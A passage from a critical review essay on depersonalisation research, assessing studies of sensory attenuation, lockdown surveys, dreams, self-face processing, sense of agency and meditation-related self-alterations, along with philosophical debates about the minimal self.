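The methods for a direct test already exist. Researchers can ask people to match a force by pressing on themselves, as in the studies of schizophrenia, or compare the brain's response to a tone when people trigger it and when they only listen. Eckert and colleagues analysed an experiment in which 32 people stroked a textured surface with one finger and reported whether they had felt a brief vibration on it. People often miss such vibrations while they are moving, especially when the vibrations resemble what the stroking should produce.

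If attenuation fails in depersonalisation, patients should miss fewer of these vibrations than other people do. Saini and colleagues' model, in which only interoceptive channels lose precision, does not predict this. The experiment could therefore distinguish the two theories better than heartbeat counting can. It would need a condition in which the finger stays still, because patients might be better or worse at detecting touch in general.

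### Screens, dreams and self-monitoring

Two large surveys that Ciaunica co-authored are relevant to overthinking, though neither measured it. For *Zoomed out*, 622 people who had been through a lockdown reported in spring 2021 their weekly hours on eight activities, both at that time and before the pandemic. The researchers expected more screen time to go with more depersonalisation, and more physical activity with less.

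The correlations with depersonalisation were weak. The clearest was for computer games, with a rank correlation of 0.10 for time spent playing and 0.14 for the increase since before the pandemic. A correlation of 0.10 on this measure means roughly that, if two people differ in both gaming and depersonalisation, the one who plays more has the higher depersonalisation score about 55% of the time. Time in online meetings had a correlation of 0.08, but the increase in meetings had no significant correlation. Exercise was associated with slightly lower scores (−0.07).

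The survey tested seventeen such correlations without correcting for the number of tests. With a standard correction, the results for gaming would remain significant, but those for online meetings and exercise would not. Manual work, such as gardening or pottery, was unrelated to depersonalisation, although the 2022 paper cites this survey as evidence that such work goes with low levels of depersonalisation.

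The average depersonalisation score was 49.3, three times the 16.3 found in an Italian study from before the pandemic, and 24% of participants reached the clinical threshold, compared with 2% in Italy. The survey paper presented this as indirect evidence that lockdown had increased depersonalisation. But Kusztor and colleagues recruited volunteers through the same website in spring 2024, long after the lockdowns, and found an average of 46.7, with 20% reaching the threshold. The high scores are probably due more to who answers online surveys than to lockdown.

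Gaming might cause detachment, but detached people might also play more, or stress might lead to both. Even if gaming were the cause, overthinking would not be the obvious reason, because games draw attention away from the self, and some of Simeon and colleagues' patients found that absorbing tasks brought relief. The survey paper instead suggests that the still body and the lack of touch explain the link.

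Dreams offer another way to study overthinking, because people reflect on themselves less when asleep. Ciaunica and colleagues predicted that people with depersonalisation would feel closer to their "former" self in dreams. Gwyther and colleagues surveyed 514 people about how often they had certain kinds of dreams. Those with higher depersonalisation scores more often watched their dreams from outside, as if they were not present (a correlation of 0.28). They also had more nightmares (0.33), more dreams in which their body seemed altered (0.24) and more dreams with distinct sensations such as touch or pain (0.23).

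Watching dreams from outside suggests that depersonalisation continues during sleep, whereas vivid bodily sensations in dreams might suggest that the body returns. Gwyther and colleagues call this "a mixed picture". The sensations are weak evidence that dreams are a refuge, since they include pain, and the correlation disappeared among the 223 people who scored at least 50. People with higher scores also remembered more dreams, which may have led them to report more dream experiences of every kind. The survey did not ask whether anyone felt closer to their former self, so the prediction remains untested. Mayer-Gross had earlier found that some patients felt relief in dreams while others felt intensely unreal.

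Neither survey can separate cause from consequence, which would take an experiment that changes how much people attend to themselves. Ciaunica and colleagues describe one in which healthy people with poor heartbeat perception improved when looking at their own face or reading words about their own life. They predict that reading such words would worsen heartbeat perception in people with high levels of depersonalisation. If participants also rated their detachment before and after, the same experiment could show whether thinking about oneself increases detachment.

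Treatment trials can also test causes. In 2023, Millman and colleagues ran an online trial of dance and movement for depersonalisation. With a suitable comparison, such a trial can show whether moving helps. To show that it helps by reducing overthinking, researchers would also have to measure self-monitoring and compare dance with an equally absorbing activity that involves no movement. Participants may also report what they think the researchers hope to hear, a problem that Ciaunica and colleagues raise about tests of their own predictions.

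The most direct evidence about causes comes from magnetic stimulation of the brain. Saini and colleagues cite two case studies and two trials in which inhibiting the lateral prefrontal cortex temporarily reduced symptoms. In a patient being treated for depression, exciting the same region brought on depersonalisation. These results suggest that prefrontal activity can contribute to detachment and is not only a reaction to it. They don't show whether that activity suppresses signals from the body, as Saini and colleagues believe, or is the constant self-examination that Ciaunica and colleagues call overthinking.

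## Which parts of the self are disturbed and which are spared

Depersonalisation affects some aspects of the self more than others. Patients know their names and recognise their hands as their own, even when neither feels right. Ciaunica and various co-authors have tested some of these aspects separately in volunteers with high and low scores on the Cambridge Depersonalisation Scale. They found signs that high scorers process their own faces differently, but no clear difference in their sense of agency.

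### Names, shapes and faces

People usually respond faster and more accurately to information about themselves than to information about strangers. This holds even for a triangle that an experimenter has just told them is "theirs". Woźniak, McEllin and colleagues (2023), in *Depersonalization Affects Self-Prioritization of Bodily, but Not Abstract Self-Related Information*, used a matching task to measure this advantage for people's own names and for shapes and avatar faces assigned to them.

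Among the 180 participants, both groups showed the usual advantage for their own names and shapes, and the low group also showed it for their avatar faces. The high group responded more accurately to avatar faces in general, and faster to those assigned to a stranger. They therefore processed their own avatar adequately but treated it as less special.

*Depersonalization and self-representation*, a summary on Woźniak's website, calls this a "clean double dissociation" between a bodily self and a conceptual one. A double dissociation also requires the opposite case, people with a normal advantage for faces and an abnormal one for shapes, and the experiment did not find any. The summary also describes the faces as the participants' own, but they were avatars that participants had to accept as theirs. People in the high group more often used avatars of a different gender in everyday life, so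 they may relate to avatars differently.

It is also unclear whether the task measures how strongly people feel that something is theirs. How much participants identified with their avatar or shape did not correlate with how much faster or more accurately they responded to it.

Farmer, Cataldo and colleagues (2020), in *The Detached Self*, used people's real faces and combined sight with touch. They gave participants a weak electrical pulse on each cheek, one stronger than the other. People often notice only the stronger pulse, but seeing fingers touch both cheeks of a face at the same time can help them notice both. In earlier studies, seeing one's own face helped most. In this study, participants watched their own face, a stranger's face or an American football while fingers either touched it or stopped beside it.

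In the high group, seeing the touch raised accuracy by 11 percentage points for the stranger's face but only 3 points for their own, a non-significant gain. The low group did not benefit significantly from either face. Because the low group should have shown the usual bias towards their own face but did not, the absence of that bias in the high group is hard to interpret. Both groups also benefited from seeing the football touched, which earlier studies had not found. The analysis included only 40 of the 63 people tested, 18 of them in the high group.

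Across all 40 participants, people with more anomalous body experiences had less bias towards their own face. These experiences explained 13% of the variation in that bias. But when the researchers added the other three groups of symptoms to the analysis, none of the four was a significant independent predictor, so the link may not be specific to the body.

Farmer and colleagues suggest that people in the high group sense their own bodies less precisely and rely more on what they see. This is the opposite of the 2022 account, in which bodily signals are too precise, although Ciaunica co-authored both papers. The high group were also more inclined to report two touches regardless of what they saw. Brain recordings avoid this bias, and Farmer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Adler and colleagues that used them. When people in that study's high group watched faces being touched, their brain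 responses did not show the usual advantage for their own face.

Experiments on body illusions have had conflicting results. Kanayama and colleagues (2009) found that a group high in depersonalisation was considerably more susceptible to the rubber hand illusion. In *The manipulation of top-down interpretation as one’s symptomatic body*, participants with stronger depersonalisation had a weaker illusion of owning a whole body, but only if they did the neutral version of the task first.

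In *Self-portrait of a Stranger*, Maister and Ciaunica (2025) studied how people remember their own faces. In their method, which Neuroscience News describes in an article on Maister's earlier work, people choose which of two random faces looks more like them, and repeat this several hundred times. Averaging their choices produces a "mental selfie". People with more depersonalisation produced portraits that were less accurate but more precise and detailed, as if they clearly remembered a slightly different person. Independent raters thought these faces looked younger and more emotionless.

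Those two features were related to anomalous memory experiences, so the portraits may reflect a disturbance of memory as much as of the bodily self. Maister's earlier work also found that people's beliefs about their personality influence their mental selfies. People see their own faces only in mirrors and pictures. These experiments mostly concern the body as an object, whereas the 2022 account is about the body that people use without noticing it.

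### The sense of agency

Movement is a better test of that account, because the account predicts that failed attenuation makes people feel less in control of their actions. Ciaunica, Ayache and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit and implicit sense of agency in depersonalisation experiences*, tested this using intentional binding. When people press a key and a tone follows, the delay seems shorter than an equal delay between two tones they did not cause. Researchers use this compression as an implicit measure of agency because participants don't have to judge whether they were in control.

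The researchers screened 868 people with the Cambridge scale, and 115 who scored above 50 or below 20 did the task online. Exclusions for missing data, missed trials or extreme estimates left 46 people in the high group and 47 in the low group. Participants heard either two tones or a tone after their own key press, and estimated the delay, which was 100, 300, 500, 700 or 900 milliseconds. After each key press, they rated their sense of agency on a nine-point scale.

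Binding is the difference between the two estimates. If someone judges a delay to be 600 milliseconds when it separates two tones but 540 when it follows a key press, the binding is 60 milliseconds. Ciaunica and colleagues expected the high group to show less binding and report less agency.

Neither prediction held. Binding averaged 10.4 milliseconds in the high group and 7.6 in the low group. This tiny difference was opposite to the prediction and not significant after correction for multiple tests. Felt agency declined with longer delays in both groups. The decline was clearer in the high group, but its overall steepness did not differ significantly between the two.

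The task barely produced the binding effect it was meant to measure. Averaged over all delays, people judged the interval to be 445 milliseconds between tones and 436 after a key press, a difference that was not significant after correction. Binding appeared only at delays of 500 milliseconds or more, while earlier studies usually found that it weakens as delays grow. Because the task measured binding so poorly, it could have missed a real difference between groups.

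The groups were also poorly matched in age and gender. The high group averaged 27 years old and included 41 women and 5 men, while the low group averaged 34 and included 22 women and 25 men. The analysis adjusted for both, but this is less reliable when groups differ so much. Age was also related to how binding changed with delay.

The high group misjudged the delay between two tones by an average of 101 milliseconds, compared with 86 in the other group, but the groups did not differ significantly after key presses. Ciaunica and colleagues suggest that moving helps depersonalised people perceive time normally. But a difference that is significant in only one condition does not show that the conditions differ. They also appear to have counted each person's five average errors as if they came from five people, which makes a chance difference look more reliable than it is.

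The other result is a supposed dissociation between felt and implicit agency. Across the whole sample, people whose felt agency changed more with delay also tended to show a larger change in binding (a correlation of 0.23). Ciaunica and colleagues conclude that this link exists in the low group but not in the high group, and propose hyper-reflexivity as a possible explanation. But the correlations were 0.25 in the low group and 0.15 in the high group, and neither was significant. If the true correlations were equal, groups of this size would differ by at least that much about 60% of the time, so there is little evidence of a group difference for hyper-reflexivity to explain.

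The null result weakens the account's step from failed attenuation to a loss of control. If people in the high group attenuate poorly, this had no detectable effect on their sense of having caused a tone. The result does not refute the claim that attenuation fails, because binding concerns the timing of a tone, not the strength of a sensation.

Ciaunica and her co-authors could reply that people rated what they knew rather than what they felt. Binding was meant to avoid that problem, but researchers disagree about whether it measures agency or only the perception of time and causes. Alternatively, agency over simple actions may really be intact in depersonalisation. That would fit the exception that Limanowski and Friston make for beliefs about current actions, but it wouldn't explain why patients feel like robots.

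### What volunteers can show

The cut-off for a "high" group is usually 50, well below the clinical threshold. When Farmer and colleagues screened 373 people, a quarter scored at least 50 and 41% scored 20 or less. People in between took no part, so the "low" group was also selected. Farmer and colleagues think this may be why their low group didn't respond to the touched faces, as unusually low scorers may rely less on what they see when judging touch.

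The studies also use different cutoffs. *Confrontation with others' emotions changes bodily resonance differently* counts everyone below 50 as low, so a person who scores 40 is in the low group there but in neither group in the other two studies. Farmer and colleagues excluded people who took antidepressants or antipsychotics. This made depression or psychosis less likely to explain the results, but it also made the high group less like patients, who often have other conditions.

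Someone with frequent episodes may also feel normal during an experiment. Farmer and colleagues had participants repeat the questionnaire on the day and removed those who no longer fitted their group, but its questions cover the past six months rather than the time of testing. A difference between volunteers can suggest what to look for in patients, but finding no difference is weak evidence about patients, particularly during an episode.

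### Whether the basic self disappears

Patients with depersonalisation report that they can think about themselves, often more than they want to, and that they know who they are, but that they lack an ordinary sense of self. Their accounts support the conclusion that reflection and self-knowledge are not enough to produce one. The normal results for names and shapes add some experimental support.

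But reflection is not entirely spared. Charlton can describe her inner life in detail, but says she cannot make it into "any kind of meaningful narrative that I occupy and own". Fingelkurts and Fingelkurts (2025), in *Self, Me, or I?*, distinguish a witnessing "Self", a bodily and emotional "Me" and a reflective, narrative "I". In their view, depersonalisation disorder weakens the "Me" and the "I" and strengthens the "Self". People with the disorder seem to keep their knowledge of the facts of their lives better than the feeling of having lived them.

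It is harder to show that the self feels absent because the felt bodily self is missing. Emotional numbing, strange memories and derealisation usually accompany bodily detachment, and any of them might be the cause. The theories also differ on what has happened to the body. In Saini and colleagues' model, the brain suppresses the body's signals, so an ordinary sense of self would depend on feeling the body. Ciaunica and colleagues instead describe "an abnormal elevation of higher-order self-related processing" that begins with bodily signals that are too strong, which would mean that people need to be able to ignore the body to have an ordinary sense of self.

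Philosophers also disagree about whether the pre-reflective self disappears in depersonalisation or only changes. Alexandre Billon argues that patients lack "mineness", the sense that an experience is one's own. He cites a patient of the psychiatrist Pierre Janet who received a painful stimulus on her hand. She said that it hurt and that her arm felt like withdrawing, "but it was not a genuine pain". If Billon is right, depersonalisation is a counterexample to the thesis that every experience has mineness.

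Ciaunica, Charlton and Farmer agree that mineness is disturbed but deny that the basic self is gone. They compare this to a window whose glass is cracked but still there. They point out that the patient's body still tried to protect itself, and that patients still say "it is me". Neither observation settles the matter, because a reflex can protect an arm without any feeling that the arm is one's own, and a person can conclude "it is me" from memory and common sense.

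In a deliberately provocative footnote, Ciaunica, Charlton and Farmer go further and suggest that people lose the self only when the body becomes a corpse. On that definition, no report from a living person could count against their thesis. A better argument for the thesis is that patients never seem to wonder whose detachment they are feeling. This suggests that experience can still belong to someone in a minimal sense after the warmer feeling of ownership has gone. Billon's patients lack that feeling, but it is less clear that their experiences no longer belong to them in the minimal sense.

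Giovanna Colombetti and Matthew Ratcliffe argue that people feel the world through their bodies, so that when bodily feeling changes, "the world ceases to matter". On this view, feeling detached is a way of relating to one's body and the world, not simply the absence of something. This would explain why depersonalisation and derealisation so often occur together. It also makes it harder to treat the bodily self as a separate component that could fail without changing anything else.

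Researchers who identified exactly which feeling is disturbed would learn about the sense of self, but not necessarily about what a self is, a question Ciaunica, Charlton and Farmer explicitly leave aside. Also, what disrupts a process may not reveal what the process consists of. Loud music can stop a conversation even though silence is not part of one. Similarly, if overly strong bodily signals disrupt the sense of self, it does not follow that the sense of self is made of bodily signals.

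### The comparison with meditation

Some people spend years trying to lose their ordinary sense of self. One meditator whom Ciaunica, Charlton and Farmer quote felt his vision pull back "like a camera lens zooming out", until he was looking from behind his own eyes. Charlton described the start of her illness in almost the same words. In *Buddhist meditation and changes in the Sense of Self*, Lindahl and Britton (2019) interviewed meditators who had run into difficulties and found changes in their life story, ownership, agency, embodiment, boundaries and basic sense of self. Some welcomed these changes and others found them distressing, and their interpretations ranged from Buddhist insight to depersonalisation.

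Deane, Miller and Wilkinson (2020), in *Losing Ourselves*, use active inference to explain the difference. They propose that the sense of self comes from the brain's estimate of how well it can control what happens to it. The brain tracks how quickly its prediction errors shrink. When they shrink faster than expected, this feels good and raises confidence in the current plan. When they shrink more slowly, it feels bad and lowers that confidence.

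During torture or other inescapable pain, no plan works. The brain loses confidence in one action, then in switching to another, and finally in its ability to control anything. But it cannot give up the goal of a healthy body, so the prediction errors continue. In Deane and colleagues' account, the only remaining escape is to shut down the process that produces the feelings, and the sense of self is lost as well. The world looks flat because no action seems worth taking.

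Deane and colleagues regard meditation and depersonalisation as opposites with respect to control, although they sound similar. Someone who watches an itch without scratching it learns to give less precision to the goal of getting rid of it, so the itch remains but feels less urgent. With practice, the meditator gains control over which goals matter and comes to see the self as something the brain constructs.

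Meditators also make their mental processes opaque on purpose, often without distress. Opacity alone therefore cannot explain why depersonalisation is so unpleasant, and the 2022 account has to rely on the loss of control and the anxious monitoring to explain the distress.

*A cross-sectional survey on depersonalization/derealization and meditation-induced alterations of the self* (Pons, Galante and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 people whose experiences of this kind had come from meditation with 61 whose experiences had other triggers, such as trauma, stress or cannabis. The groups did not differ significantly on the Cambridge scale or any of its subscales, but they did on questionnaires about mystical experience, ego dissolution, challenging experiences and mindfulness. The meditation group rated their experiences as much more positive, though most people in both groups called theirs mixed.

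The Cambridge scores are similar partly because everyone had to have had an experience resembling depersonalisation to take part. The difference in how people felt about the experience is more informative. Deane and colleagues hold that depersonalisation is inherently unpleasant because it consists in a loss of control. In 2003, Hunter and colleagues proposed that brief detachment is a normal response to stress and becomes chronic when people interpret it as a catastrophe, which makes them more anxious and so more detached.

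The survey fits Hunter and colleagues' view slightly better, because similar symptoms went with very different feelings. Deane and colleagues could answer that the two groups differed in how much control they had, which the Cambridge scale doesn't measure. To test this, researchers would have to ask people how much control they felt they had before and during the experience, and whether they could end it.
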